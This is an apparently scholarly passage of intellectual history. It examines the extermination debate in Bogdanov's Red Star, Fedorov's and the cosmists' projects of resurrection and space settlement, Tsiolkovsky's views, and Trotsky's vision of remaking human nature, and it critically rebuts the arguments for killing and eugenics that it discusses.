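Menni, who is chairing the session, says that most of the audience agrees with Netti and that he nearly does too, but he spends his speech on fuel. Mass settlement would take tens of thousands of ships and a hundred times as much radioactive material as Mars now uses. Large-scale protein production would need the same material, and known reserves are shrinking. Previous expeditions have found deposits close to the surface of Venus, while Earth's useful deposits are probably deep underground and might take decades to find. Menni therefore proposes sending a small mining expedition to Venus for several years, although perhaps only a fraction of its members would come back.

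The congress adopts Menni's plan. No speaker after him returns to the question of whether the Martians may exterminate another people, and he says they can decide about mass colonisation later. The archive labels the resolution tentative. Most of the delegates dislike Sterni's proposal, but they never vote on his principle, and Menni's point about fuel would hold equally well if Earth were uninhabited. If the Martians found shallow radium on Earth, only the moral objection would remain.

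The recording devastates Leonid, and he is delirious for days. He then flies to Sterni's observatory, where Sterni calmly tells him that the plan is now out of the question. Sterni has not entirely disowned it, but he would no longer defend it so confidently, because Leonid's recovery and work among the Martians have partly refuted the argument for it. Leonid picks up a heavy instrument on a metal tripod and kills him with it. He soon realises that he has also destroyed the evidence in Earth's favour, because the best candidate Menni could find has committed murder. Leonid is sure that Sterni's idea will revive and that Earth is doomed.

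The Martians do not take revenge on Leonid. They send him home to a hospital, and Netti later follows him there and tells him that he was ill. This is consistent with her speech, in which she said the Martians, not Earth, should be ashamed if their guest came to harm.

### If the newcomers are better in every way

Netti's concession protects Earth's people only because of certain facts about Earth. If Earth had been a younger Mars, with one language and a peaceful history but a few centuries behind, her reasoning might have allowed the Martians to kill its people, even though they needed only time to catch up. That is hard to accept, since nobody thinks adults may kill children for being at an earlier stage. Enno makes the same comparison in the art museum, remarking that a statue of a young boy is Leonid's world, still in its infancy. If the comparison holds, Earth's backwardness is a reason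 for the Martians to be patient.

An argument based on irreplaceable variety also gives more reason to preserve a kind than to spare its individual members. In his afterword to the 1984 translation, the historian of science Loren Graham compares Netti's plea with later ecologists' arguments for preserving whales and dolphins. The comparison is apt, but someone who cares only about saving a species can accept the deaths of many whales as long as enough survive to breed. By the same reasoning, the Martians could have kept a few million people alive, along with their languages and libraries, and killed the rest. Netti would surely have been horrified, but she would have needed another argument to explain why this was wrong.

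Her principle may also forbid more than she wants. Venus has animals, which Sterni calls monsters, and an enormous variety of bacteria. Nobody could recreate these either, yet she doesn't mention them when she recommends settling Venus. She could reply that conscious life matters more, but then she too would be ranking forms of life as higher and lower.

The hardest case for Netti's argument is a successor that surpasses humanity in everything, including variety, and carries on all of its languages and ideas. Her main objection would no longer apply, because nothing irreplaceable would disappear, but people would still have been killed. To object on their behalf, she would have to argue that being better gives no one permission to kill, and she never makes that argument.

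Sterni's argument also faces a hard case. If a higher form of life may destroy a lower one that stands in its way, then a civilisation as far above Mars as Mars is above Earth may destroy the Martians. Sterni could accept this without contradicting himself, but he would then have to tell his audience that their own children's lives depended on no higher civilisation needing Mars.

### People alive and people not yet born

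Earth had about 1.7 billion inhabitants in 1908. On Sterni's figures, the Martians would need roughly 70 to 85 years after the shortage began to add as many people as they had killed, even without counting the descendants those people would have had. His calculation supports killing only because he counts most human lives as worth almost nothing.

Even if he counted them equally, nobody is deprived of anything when a Martian is never conceived, while a person who is killed loses the rest of a life. Most people would therefore see a great difference between preventing births and killing, as Netti does. Her example of the midwife illustrates this difference poorly, because the child is already in the womb, whereas the surplus Martians have not even been conceived. Preventing their births is therefore easier to defend than the case she compares it with.

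Anyone who judges outcomes by the total amount of good life in them will disagree. On that view, a happy life that never begins is a loss, and enough such losses could outweigh 1.7 billion deaths. If Earth could support ten billion contented Martians for a million years, Sterni's arithmetic would look much stronger. Netti could answer that humanity might do as well in the same time, but that relies on an uncertain prediction about Earth's future. So does her promise that union with Earth will endlessly compensate Mars for having fewer children. If Earth had nothing to offer, her promise would fail, but its people would presumably still want to live.

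To answer Sterni, it is enough to say that the living should provide for whoever will be born but need not bring more people into existence, and certainly need not kill to make room for them. Ignoring future people altogether would be a mistake, because a generation that did so could burn all the coal and cut down all the forests with a clear conscience. The choice would be harder if Martians already alive were about to starve. But the Institute's forecast assumes the present rate of growth, so limiting births early enough should prevent the famine.

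Neither Enno nor Sterni examines whether such a limit would in fact ruin Martian life. Aleksandra and Milan Djurasovic (2021), in an essay on Bogdanov's utopia for the socialist magazine Monthly Review, trace the whole dilemma to this omission. They argue that the Martians treat nature as an enemy and growth as victory, so they solve each shortage by creating another and never ask how many people their planet can support. The criticism fits Enno and Sterni well, but it is less fair to Netti, who is willing to limit births temporarily as a last resort.

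### A right not to be killed

A shorter answer to Sterni is that people have a right not to be killed, however backward they are and however useful their land is to others. This right would protect individuals as well as kinds of life, and it would not depend on what Earth might become. It would also answer Sterni's claim that painless killing is not cruel, because death takes away a person's future whether or not it hurts.

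Neither speaker makes such a right central, and Netti has already explained why a Martian might not think of it. At the hospital she tells Leonid that force on Mars is either a symptom of disease or "the rational act of a rational being", that no moral or legal code governs it, and that a reasonable person is incapable of unnecessary violence. Stites notes that Bogdanov himself found binding moral norms repugnant. A Martian who opposes a massacre therefore has to show that it is irrational. Sterni's proposal to kill 1.7 billion people is a good test of Netti's claim about reasonable people, since he is sane, well informed and reasonable in manner.

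Believers in rights usually make an exception for self-defence, and Sterni predicts that Earth's people would attack the settlers. But the settlers would have provoked Earth's people by taking their land, so they would have no more right to strike first than a burglar who expects the householder to fight back.

### Colonies and besieged socialism

Readers of *Red Star* in 1908 had a recent example of extermination for land in South West Africa, where German troops had been killing the Herero and Nama since 1904. H. G. Wells had opened *The War of the Worlds* (1898) by comparing his Martian invaders with the Europeans who destroyed the Tasmanians, and Stites thinks Bogdanov may have drawn on the book. Sterni condemns Earth's colonial policy as systematic plunder, but then argues that Earth's people leave most of their resources unused and that Mars could make better use of them. European colonists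 often said the same about the lands they took.

Graham notes that it was odd for a Marxist to give a socialist planet a Colonial Group, since Marxists usually blamed colonies on late capitalism. The Martians have no capitalists seeking profits, yet their growing population and industry push them towards colonies too. Staal (2019), in *Comrades in Deep Future*, contrasts the novel with present-day companies that speak of colonising a "dead planet", and compares their language with the old legal claim that inhabited land belonged to nobody. He values Bogdanov for treating colonisation as a dilemma, but his description of it as a debate about whether communist Mars should colonise capitalist Earth understates a proposal to kill everyone there. According to a notice by CCCB, a cultural centre in Barcelona, the Martians propose destroying humanity because it failed to overthrow capitalism. In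 the novel they are worried about food, and capitalism matters to Sterni mainly because it makes Earth's people dangerous neighbours.

The debate also has a background in biology. When Adams (1989) discusses it in *"Red Star": Another Look at Aleksandr Bogdanov*, he cites *Mutual Aid* (1902), in which the anarchist Peter Kropotkin argued that cooperation helps species survive, and *Darwin without Malthus*, Daniel Todes's history of Russian evolutionary thought. Thomas Malthus had held that population tends to outrun food, and Darwin based his account of the struggle for existence partly on that idea. Sterni reasons like a Malthusian, since he thinks two growing peoples must fight over a limited supply. Netti agrees with Kropotkin only in part. She hopes the two peoples can cooperate, but she also says that millions of species on Earth crowded one another out and so made way for more perfect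 ones.

Later readers have admired Sterni most as a forecaster. Stites calls his lines about besieged socialist countries the novel's most striking prediction. Within a dozen years Soviet Russia had been through civil war, foreign intervention and terror. Rumyantseva and Steila (2023), in *Aleksandr Bogdanov's Concept of Revolution and the Organisation of State*, connect the passage with what Bogdanov wrote after the Bolsheviks took power. In a letter of late 1917 to his brother-in-law Anatoly Lunacharsky, a member of the new government, he complained that socialism had entrusted itself to soldiers' bayonets. He argued from tektology that when some parts of a system are less organised than others, the less organised parts determine how the system deals with its surroundings. In his view, the Bolshevik party had adopted "the logic of soldiers' barracks" because soldiers had flooded into it,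 and it now treated every problem as a matter for force.

The connection is reasonable, although the two diagnoses differ. Sterni expects enemies outside a socialist country to deform it, while Bogdanov in 1917 worried mainly about the army's influence within the party. The accuracy of Sterni's forecast does little to support his conclusion, because the damage to socialism would not justify killing the people who live under it.

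### Whether Bogdanov agreed with Netti

Bogdanov plainly wanted readers to prefer Netti. She has the audience's sympathy and the hero's love. Graham finds her speech the most moving part of the novel and takes it as Bogdanov's own plea for tolerance and variety. He also reads Mars and Earth as socialism and capitalism, two successive periods of history, which makes the debate partly about what victorious socialists should do with the people and culture of the old order. Bogdanov's sympathies on this were fairly clear, since he wanted workers to master the older culture and not merely destroy it.

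But Bogdanov gave Sterni many of his own opinions. Lunacharsky, reviewing the book when it came out, thought Sterni's speech was its high point. Netti also makes the concession about lower stages, which Bogdanov did not need to include. He seems to have shared Sterni's belief that societies stand at higher and lower stages, and to have rejected only Sterni's conclusion from it.

The plot gives Netti's hope of union some support, though not much. Leonid collapses twice on Mars and kills a man. He later blames his habits as a solitary intellectual and suggests that Menni try an ordinary worker next time. He still regards Netti's love for him as proof that the two worlds can unite. In the foreword to *Engineer Menni* (1913), he is living on Mars again, as a translator. The Martians have decided not to interfere directly on Earth for now, and to acquaint its people with their civilisation gradually.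 Leonid agrees, because he thinks Earth's military rulers would devastate the planet within months if they learned what the Martians know about the structure of matter. Sterni had given a similar warning about handing Martian technology to Earth's rulers.

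## Abolishing death and settling space: Soviet cosmism

The Martians in Bogdanov's fiction end their own lives when their strength fails, and their society accepts this. Some other Russians of his time thought death was the main problem to solve, and one of them wanted to resurrect everyone who had already died. Historians now usually call these thinkers Russian cosmists, or Soviet cosmists if they worked or found readers after 1917.

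### A name that came later

The historian Michael Hagemeister (2021), in *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel*, calls Russian cosmism a typical case of the "invention of a tradition". He dates the invention to the late Soviet period and cites a 1970 encyclopedia article on the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky as one of the earliest uses of the term. Later writers named Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and Vernadsky among the founders of cosmism. One biographer claimed that Tsiolkovsky joined a circle of Biocosmists that included Vernadsky. Hagemeister writes that no such circle existed and that the real Biocosmists were a short-lived group of anarchists and poets.

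Others think the name refers to something real. George Young, in *The Russian Cosmists* (2012), groups several writers of the 1920s as Fedorov's followers, including the Biocosmists and the philosopher Valerian Muravyov. The critic Boris Groys, in *Leaving the Earth*, an interview in the art journal e-flux, finds a shared pattern of thought that joins the Christian hope of salvation to the Marxist faith in technology. This describes the 1920s fairly well, but Fedorov took his faith in technology from his own reading of Christianity, not from Marx.

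A label can be useful even if the people it covers never used it, as "Neoplatonist" is, but "cosmism" leads readers to attribute one thinker's ideas to another. ArtReview's *Russian Cosmism* (2018), a review of an anthology that Groys edited, wrongly credits Tsiolkovsky with Fedorov's argument that people must colonise space to make room for the resurrected dead. Tsiolkovsky did not believe that anyone really dies, so he saw no need for resurrection. The same anthology includes Bogdanov's story about the immortal who burns himself to death. Even Aleksandrov, who defends the cosmists against Hagemeister in *The concept of Russian cosmism by Michael Hagemeister*, argues that they had no common political programme and often held opposite views.

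In 1923 "cosmism" meant a fashion in poetry. The worker-poets of the Kuznitsa ("The Smithy") group wrote verses in which the proletariat took command of the stars. Trotsky made fun of them in *Literature and Revolution*: "Let us put the proletarian hoop on the barrel of the universe at once." He suspected that they wrote about space because life on Earth was so hard to write about, and he warned that this would lead them into mysticism. He was criticising poets for avoiding their job, not objecting to space travel or commenting on Fedorov.

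### Fedorov's common task

Fedorov was the illegitimate son of a prince. He taught in provincial schools and then worked for 25 years as a librarian in Moscow, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)*. After his death, his friends published his writings and gave them away because they thought his principles required it.

Fedorov's argument begins with the family. Children receive life from their parents and take their place as the parents age and die. Fedorov thought this was natural but shameful, because a child who loved its parents would not accept their death as a condition of its own life. Any decent person would save a drowning father, and Fedorov saw no reason for that duty to end when the father died, if there was a way to bring him back.

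He disliked the idea of progress for the same reason. If each generation is better than the last, then the earlier ones served mainly to advance the later ones. Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, quote his verdict that "progress is true hell", and that the truly human task is to lead its victims out. They connect his anger with the droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century, when he came to see nature as a deadly force that people had never seriously tried to control.

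Fedorov thought people already partly understood their duty to the dead. In *The Museum, Its Meaning and Mission*, Fedorov (2015) asks why an age that values only what is useful carefully preserves useless things. He answers that museums are what remains of ancestor worship, and that they keep the belongings of the dead because people have not really given the dead up. He wanted museums to go further and bring the dead themselves back to life.

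He called the project the common task. It had several parts:

- Everyone would take part in research. Fedorov thought the division between the learned and the unlearned did more harm than the division between rich and poor, because those who knew things did not act and those who acted did not know.
- People would learn to control the weather, and eventually the movements of the planets. Fedorov called the last stage "astrocontrol".
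- They would find the scattered particles of their ancestors' bodies and put them together again. Each generation would restore its own parents, who would restore theirs, back to the first human beings.
- They would learn to rebuild their own bodies from atoms, so that they could live in any environment and settle other worlds.

Resurrecting the dead made settling space a practical necessity. In passages from the English translation reproduced in Vox Nova's *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, Fedorov argues that nobody could solve the problem Malthus had raised without settling space. He was right about the scale of the problem. Demographers estimate that somewhat more than 100 billion people have been born. If they all came back to Earth and divided all the land equally, including Antarctica, each would have a plot less than 40 metres on each side.

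Fedorov meant all this as Christianity. Dobieszewski explains that he distinguished resurrection, which Christ underwent and humans cannot imitate, from raising the dead, which Christ did for Lazarus and humans can learn to do. Fedorov thought people had good reason to take on this task themselves. If they refused, God might still raise the dead without their help, but then only the elect would be saved and the rest would suffer for ever.

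Fedorov was not a socialist, though he agreed with socialists about a good deal. He blamed industry for driving peasants off the land, and added that it cut them off from their ancestors' graves. But he thought socialists had chosen too small a problem. "As long as there is death, there is likewise poverty," he wrote, and people in a society that shared its wealth equally would still lose everything when they died. He also objected to class struggle, since he wanted the whole species to work together under the Russian tsar. Chepurin and Dubilet nevertheless describe his project as the most expansive communism imaginable, because it includes the dead. Their description fits who would benefit from the project better than who would be in charge of it.

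### What the revolutionaries changed

The Biocosmists adopted Fedorov's aims without his belief in God. In their 1922 manifesto, quoted in ArtReview, they declared two "essential and real rights of man": the right to exist, which meant immortality, resurrection and rejuvenation, and the freedom to move in cosmic space. In an English version on Moscow State University's *Biokosmizm* page, they reason that any natural law is only a temporary balance of forces, so people can upset the balance that produces death by introducing new forces. They also wanted to steer the Earth like a ship.

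Their founder, Alexander Svyatogor, gave the fullest argument in *Our Affirmations* (Svyatogor, 2015). He held that the fear of death makes people timid, false and base, and that death is also at the root of "monstrous private ownership" and of conflict between classes and nations. The second problem he saw was confinement in space, because people tied to one place put their own town, country or race first. Even internationalism is parochial by this standard, since it is limited to Earth. He thought the workers' revolution had to abolish classes before humanity could organise itself for the larger struggle against these limits, but that revolutionaries should adopt the larger aim immediately.

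Svyatogor's claim about property is doubtful. People do save and hoard partly because they fear for the future, but death also breaks up fortunes and removes tyrants. An immortal landowner could go on buying land indefinitely. It is also not obvious that immortals would be braver, since someone who expects to live for ten thousand years has more to lose in a fatal accident than someone who expects to live for seventy. Svyatogor seems to have noticed this, because he describes resurrection as a guarantee for immortals who die by chance. Fedorov saw resurrection as a duty to one's parents, but Svyatogor treats it partly as a safeguard for the living, although he adds that it would also give new life to people who had lived before.

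Muravyov (1885–1932?) tried to supply the theory. He worked at the Central Institute of Labour, which Gastev had founded to standardise workers' movements, and in 1924 he published *Mastery over Time*. Its subtitle presents this mastery as the main task in organising labour. For Muravyov, time is only the changes in things, so whoever controls the changes in a group of things controls its time. A chemist can split water into hydrogen and oxygen and then combine them into water again. If a person is also an arrangement of elements, people who knew the arrangement could bring that person back too. Hagemeister compares this with Bogdanov's attempt at a universal science, and both men moved quickly from simple systems to complicated ones. Water is a poor model for resurrection, because any water molecule can replace another, and most people don't think of those they love as replaceable.

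An earlier movement, God-building, had offered a different kind of immortality, in which individuals die but live on in the species they have helped to build. Around 1908 Maxim Gorky and Anatoly Lunacharsky argued that socialism needed the emotional power of religion, and that workers should worship the strong, united humanity of the future. They took the basic idea from the German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, who held that people had invented God by projecting their own best powers onto an imaginary being. In Gorky's novel *A Confession* (1908), the combined will of a crowd makes a paralysed girl walk. Lenin detested God-building, and the Bolshevik meeting that expelled Bogdanov in 1909 also condemned it, though Lunacharsky later ran Soviet education.

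God-building therefore required much less of science than Fedorov's or Svyatogor's plans did, and it offered the individual much less. Leonid Krasin, a Bolshevik engineer, came closer to Fedorov. At a colleague's funeral in 1921 he predicted that science would one day be able to resurrect great historical figures, and in 1924 he joined the effort to preserve Lenin's body. Unlike Fedorov, who wanted to resurrect everyone, Krasin was thinking of heroes of the revolution.

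### Tsiolkovsky's atoms

Tsiolkovsky's philosophical writings are longer than all his work on rockets and aircraft, according to the historian Asif Siddiqi, whom Hagemeister cites. Between 1914 and 1931, he published some of them himself in Kaluga, the town where he taught. The authorities never banned them, but he printed so few copies that hardly anyone read them.

Tsiolkovsky begins with the claim that every atom can feel. In the translation of *Konstantin E. Tsiolkovsky Monism of the Universe* (2021), he defines sensitivity as the ability to sense pleasant and unpleasant things, and distinguishes it from the way all bodies respond to heat or pressure. He thinks every particle has both. In his account, an atom in a stone sleeps without dreams and does not notice time passing. An atom in an animal shares the animal's pleasures and pains, and one in a brain becomes conscious.

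On this view, nobody really dies. A human being is a temporary home for atoms, and when that person dies, the atoms sleep until they enter another living thing, which to them seems to happen at once. "Death is one of the illusions of the weak human mind," he wrote. An atom also has an interest in what it may become part of next, because if the universe contains tortured animals and miserable people, some of the atoms in a happy person will sooner or later be part of them.

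Tsiolkovsky, a vegetarian, concluded that the universe should contain no unhappy beings. In his vision, humans would improve themselves by selecting the fittest and replacing sex with artificial fertilisation or virgin birth. They would spread through space, which would also save them from asteroids and the death of the sun. They would painlessly remove every imperfect form of life they met, including all animals, most plants, and humans with serious physical or moral defects. He compared this to a gardener destroying weeds and keeping the best vegetables.

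Accounts of his views often end with a "radiant humanity" that has given up bodies and become a kind of energy. The evidence for this is weaker, because it comes from conversations that his friend Alexander Chizhevsky wrote down, and Hagemeister notes that the published versions differ substantially.

In some ways this is worse than Sterni's proposal in *Red Star* to kill the people of Earth for the Martians' benefit. Tsiolkovsky could tell his victims that it was for their own good, since their atoms would soon be part of somebody happier. But even if atoms do feel, they have no plans, no memory of the people they have belonged to, and no closer connection with one of those people than with another. Bodies also exchange most of their atoms with their surroundings throughout life, so if a person's interests went wherever the atoms went, they would be widely dispersed well before death. The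 poet Nikolai Zabolotsky, who read these booklets eagerly, objected that immortal matter was no substitute for the immortality of an individual. He was right, and if the individual is what matters, then what the gardener does is killing.

Tsiolkovsky also had to explain why older and wiser civilisations, which he was sure existed, had not already rid the Earth of life he considered inferior. He supposed that they left a few planets to develop by themselves, despite the suffering this caused, because something new might emerge. This is close to Netti's defence of humanity, but Tsiolkovsky never seems to have considered that the same argument might apply to the life he wanted to eliminate.

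### Whether socialism owes the dead their lives

Fedorov's case against progress can be turned into an objection to socialism that socialists would find hard to ignore. Socialists object when some people live on the labour of others and give nothing back. But a future socialist society would live on the labour of hundreds of generations of slaves, serfs and factory workers who never saw it. If this is unjust among the living, it should also be unjust between generations. A socialist society could give something back to the dead only by reviving them, so it must either do that or admit that it rests on exploitation.

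Flash Art's *Art Without Death* (2018) discusses Fedorov alongside Walter Benjamin, the German Marxist critic who in 1940 pictured history as an angel that longs to wake the dead while the storm of progress blows it backwards into the future. Benjamin did not suggest that technology could raise the dead. According to an e-flux discussion of his ideas, Groys argues that historical communism accepted biological death just as liberalism did.

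Epicurus thought the dead cannot be wronged, since a person who no longer exists cannot suffer anything. Most people disagree in practice. They think it wrong to break a promise to someone who has died, and the usual explanation is that it wrongs the person who was alive and cared whether the promise would be kept. The case of serfs is simpler, because their masters wronged them while they lived. But one must still show that people born later owe them compensation. The idea is not absurd, since an heir who innocently inherits a stolen painting should give it back. But much of what earlier generations did for later ones was not stolen. Parents planted orchards and built houses for their children because they wanted to, and children can be grateful for such gifts without owing a debt for them.

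The argument also doesn't cover everyone. If the debt comes from exploitation, socialists owe it to the serf but not to the landlord who had him flogged. Fedorov wanted to resurrect both, because each was somebody's father. He wrote that the museum exists to redeem life, not to judge it. His generosity comes from kinship and Christian forgiveness, so a socialist whose argument relies on exploitation cannot use it to justify resurrecting the landlord.

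It is also unclear who would come back. Atoms pass from one body to another, and in the fifth century Augustine was already worrying about who would get the flesh that a cannibal had eaten. One carbon atom is just like another, so this difficulty disappears if any atoms will do. But then a person's identity depends on how the atoms are arranged, above all in the brain, and dust does not preserve that arrangement. Light that left a medieval village may still carry some trace of the people in it, but that light is now hundreds of light years away and nobody can overtake it. Fedorov's chain of children restoring their parents would help a little, because children remember their parents, but each restoration would also copy the mistakes of the one before. If each were nine-tenths accurate, which is optimistic, the tenth in the chain would be about 35 per cent accurate.

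Even if the engineers had a perfect description of the serf, they could build two copies as easily as one, and two people living separate lives cannot both be the same serf. Some philosophers reply that exact identity matters less than people think, and that it would be enough for someone to wake up with the serf's memories and character. This may be a fair answer for a person who hopes to survive, but it is less satisfactory for paying a debt, because the money has to go to the creditor and not to someone very like him.

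The burden of resurrecting the dead would fall on the living, whom the dead outnumbered by more than 60 to one in Fedorov's day. He expected everybody to work for the common task, and he dismissed the freedom to do otherwise as "only the right to live according to one's whims". He also expected people to stop having children and put their energy into restoring their parents. Chepurin and Dubilet praise him for refusing to put the living first. But people forced to spend their lives on resurrection would also be labouring for the benefit of others, which was the original complaint about progress. Fedorov could answer that they would get their own lives back in the end, but a government that believed this could sacrifice any number of workers on the promise of resurrecting them later.

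A state that revived the dead would have to decide whom to revive first. In e-flux's *Curating Immortality*, Groys describes how the state could take over responsibility for people's immortality from the Church and run it like a museum. Museums choose what to keep, and Krasin's remark about great historical figures suggests how a revolutionary government might have chosen whom to revive.

The Russian socialist Alexander Herzen had seen the same injustice in 1850 and proposed a less demanding remedy. He asked whether people now living should be condemned to hold up a floor for others to dance on, and answered that each generation is an end in itself. On his view, a socialist troubled by the victims of progress should stop making new ones. This does nothing for the serfs, and Fedorov would have called it giving up. But people can carry out this duty without knowing how to resurrect the dead.

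### The revival in Russia

People abroad and some Russian artists now treat cosmism as a radical idea with left-wing possibilities. e-flux's *issue #88* (2018) is devoted to it and includes a conversation between Anastasia Gacheva, a leading Russian scholar of Fedorov, and the artists Arseny Zhilyaev and Anton Vidokle. Inside Russia, cosmism has more often served national pride. The Conversation's *Russian Cosmism* reports that part of the country's elite presents it as a distinctively Russian answer to Western transhumanism. Young also finds offshoots among neo-Eurasianists, who regard Russia as a civilisation separate from Europe, and among advocates of scientific immortality.

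Hagemeister writes that cosmism has fed a nationalist debate about Russian identity since the Soviet Union fell. But Alexander Dugin, later one of the best-known nationalists, attacked it in 1992 as the "occult shadow ideology" of Soviet Marxism. Publishers and artists often point out that Stalin suppressed cosmism, and e-flux's *Russian Cosmism* states that he jailed or executed many members of the movement. Several of Fedorov's followers did die in prison or by execution, but Stalin's police killed people of almost every opinion, and Tsiolkovsky received a state decoration for his seventy-fifth birthday.

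Fedorov's writing gives the nationalists some support, because he assigned Russia and its tsar the leading part in the common task. The task itself supports them less, since it would oblige Russians to help resurrect the soldiers of Napoleon's army.

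## Conscious control of human nature: Trotsky's argument

At the end of *Literature and Revolution*, Trotsky predicts that people in a socialist society will move rivers and mountains to suit themselves and then start work on their own bodies and minds. This is almost as ambitious as the wish of the poets he mocks earlier in the book, who wanted to put a hoop round the universe. The prediction comes in the final pages of a chapter that is mostly about art, including tragedy, the need for a good Soviet comedy, and the artist Vladimir Tatlin's design for a tower with rotating glass rooms. The left-communist journal International Review quotes Trotsky's biographer Isaac Deutscher, who thought that no other Marxist had viewed the classless future with "so flaming an imagination".

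### Four victories and a fifth

Trotsky presents the remaking of human nature as the next step in a long advance. In his account, people first drove "dark elements" out of industry and belief by replacing routine with scientific technique and religion with science. They did the same in politics by overthrowing monarchy for parliamentary democracy, then replacing parliament with "the clear and open Soviet dictatorship". Now they are doing it in the economy through planning. Human nature remains, hidden "in the deepest and darkest corner of the unconscious". Trotsky thinks it self-evident that the greatest efforts of science will go there.

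Trotsky's dark or blind elements seem to be whatever governs people's lives without anyone having thought it through, such as custom, a hereditary king or an economic slump. His argument is partly a forecast from a trend and partly a claim about pride. He says that people who have stopped crawling before "God, kings and capital" will not bow to the laws of heredity and "a blind sexual selection". He adds that this is entirely in accord with evolution, but that does little to support his argument, because evolution has no purpose for a plan to agree with.

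Trotsky gave a second version in exile, to social-democratic students in Copenhagen. *In Defence Of October* (Trotsky, 1932) puts the steps in a slightly different order: nature, the Church, the state, the economy and finally "man". It leaves the Soviet dictatorship out of the political step. Trotsky also added that technology freed people from the elements but then made them slaves to the machine and to supply and demand.

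The trend is weaker than he makes it look. When he wrote the chapter, the Bolsheviks had recently let markets back into the Soviet economy, so the fourth victory was far from complete. The third had gone wrong, as Trotsky (1935) later came close to admitting in *If America Should Go Communist*, where he wrote that the monopoly of a single party had bureaucratised the soviets. By that account, the Russians had got rid of the tsar without gaining control of their government. The complication he added in Copenhagen damages his argument more, because if mastering nature left people subject to the machine and the market, mastering heredity might leave them subject to something else that nobody chose.

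The fifth step also differs in kind from the others, because people who rebuild themselves also rebuild the taste by which they judge the result. People who drain a marsh can judge the result by wants they had before they started. Trotsky says that humanity will rebuild the Earth according to its own taste, and that he has "not the slightest fear that this taste will be bad". But if a change made everyone duller and content to be dull, the people it produced would consider it a success.

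Trotsky's argument had some support in Marxist writing. *Species being, the good, and Leon Trotsky* (Canel, 2026) cites Engels, who defined freedom as "control over ourselves and over external nature", and Marx, who counted human control over "his own nature" as part of real wealth. The Marx passage comes from notebooks first published in 1939, so Trotsky can't have taken the idea from there. Neither passage mentions altering the organism, and Engels was talking about making decisions with knowledge of the facts. But according to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, a former Marxist, found in Marx a "Promethean faith" that people will save themselves by gaining collective control over physical and social nature. If he was right, Trotsky only had to extend that faith to human biology.

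### From breathing to the fear of death

The programme begins modestly, with people learning to move their limbs with precision and economy at work, on walks and at play. Trotsky expects them next to try to master the half-conscious and then the unconscious processes of the body, such as breathing, blood circulation, digestion and reproduction. He also expects them to master their feelings and become conscious of their instincts, so that they can see what drives them and direct it.

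In Copenhagen he gave Sigmund Freud much of the credit for making this last part thinkable. Freud had shown that conscious thought is a small part of what goes on in the mind, and Trotsky compared exploring the rest to divers photographing strange fish on the ocean floor. The comparison unintentionally shows a limit of his argument, since observing the unconscious does not by itself give anyone power over it. Freud doubted that reason would ever have much power over the drives, and wrote in 1930 that abolishing private property would not abolish aggression.

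Trotsky's account of the fear of death is more original, though the biologist Élie Metchnikoff had published a similar idea twenty years earlier. Trotsky argues that organs and tissues grow and wear out at very different rates, and that this disharmony turns the instinct to stay alive into a "pinched, morbid and hysterical fear of death", which clouds reason and feeds fantasies about an afterlife. If the parts of the body wore out more evenly, the fear would shrink to a sensible reaction to danger. Unlike Svyatogor and the Biocosmists, he doesn't promise immortality.

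Trotsky's diagnosis is doubtful, because plenty of people fear death in their twenties, before their bodies have begun to wear out. They fear it because it would take away the rest of their lives, and a stronger and happier person would have more to lose. Trotsky may be right that illness makes the fear worse, but then better health would reduce it only to the level healthy people feel now.

Trotsky says people will bring these processes under the control of reason and will "within necessary limits", but he doesn't say what the limits are. Deliberate control is worth having when automatic control fails, but is usually a nuisance otherwise. In January 1922 doctors in Toronto gave insulin to a diabetic boy, and for the first time people could deliberately control something that a healthy pancreas regulates automatically. Insulin saved a great many lives, but anyone who has to measure, calculate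 and inject all day would gladly have a working pancreas instead.

### Training, education, experiment and selection

Trotsky names four means without distinguishing between them, although they act on different things. Training improves a living person, as it does a singer or a gymnast, and the improvement dies with that person. Education, which he calls the "psycho-physical molding of new generations", also works on individuals. A society can pass down its teaching methods, but it has to apply them afresh to every child.

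Trotsky says less about the "collective experiments" to which physiological life will become subject. He may mean experiments that a community runs or experiments on a whole community. Bogdanov's blood exchanges were a small-scale example of what Trotsky describes, and they changed the participants but did not alter their heredity.

Artificial selection is Darwin's term for breeders choosing which animals will have young. It changes the species, and nobody can undergo it alone, because it requires some people to have children and others not to. Trotsky never says who would choose or how. But he puts selection next to training as though they were the same kind of process, and he calls the result "a higher social biologic type, or, if you please, a superman". The phrase describes a being changed both by society and in its biology, and if the changes were great enough, the being he describes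 would count as posthuman.

The Belgian ecologist and Marxist Tanuro (2025), in *The Heavy Legacy of Leon Trotsky*, sees eugenics in Trotsky's argument. He quotes as evidence a sentence about improving the biological species that is not in the chapter, and Canel repeats it from him. His reading doesn't depend on that sentence, because the original does contain the words "artificial selection" and the complaint about heredity.

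### Why the average person should be an Aristotle

Trotsky ends the book by predicting that the average human being will rise "to the heights of an Aristotle, a Goethe, or a Marx", and that new peaks will rise above these. In Copenhagen he explained why he thought this possible. He gave two reasons why such people had been so rare. Almost all of them came from the middle and upper classes, while poverty stifled the talent of everyone else. The making of a human being, from conception to schooling, had also always been a matter of chance.

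International Review defends the prediction by arguing that exceptional people are themselves products of wider social forces, so they indicate what others could become once class privilege and scarcity have gone. That is a good argument for expecting more exceptional people. But if poverty had wasted nine talents out of ten, ending it would give the world ten times as many great philosophers, and they would still be extremely rare. Most children of the educated classes have been well fed and have not reached Aristotle's level. To show that the average person would reach it, Trotsky needs his second reason, which would have to include heredity or some kind of training that nobody has yet discovered.

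Even Chaparro Arenas, who defends Trotsky against green and ecosocialist attacks in *The Prophet Leon Trotsky through Environmental Critics*, calls it "utopian" to expect the average person to reach the level of the famous geniuses. Part of the difficulty is that this kind of greatness depends on being first, so although a million people might reason as well as Aristotle, they couldn't all found logic.

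### The American article

Trotsky openly used the word "eugenics" twice in the article on a communist America that he wrote in August 1934 for the popular magazine *Liberty*. The first time, he lists it among the things Soviet Americans will argue about, after transport, farming and "stratosphere communication". The second time, he contrasts the "romantic numskulls of Nazi Germany", who dream of racial purity, with Americans who will apply "genuine scientific methods". Within a century, he says, their melting pot will produce a new breed of men, "the first worthy of the name of Man".

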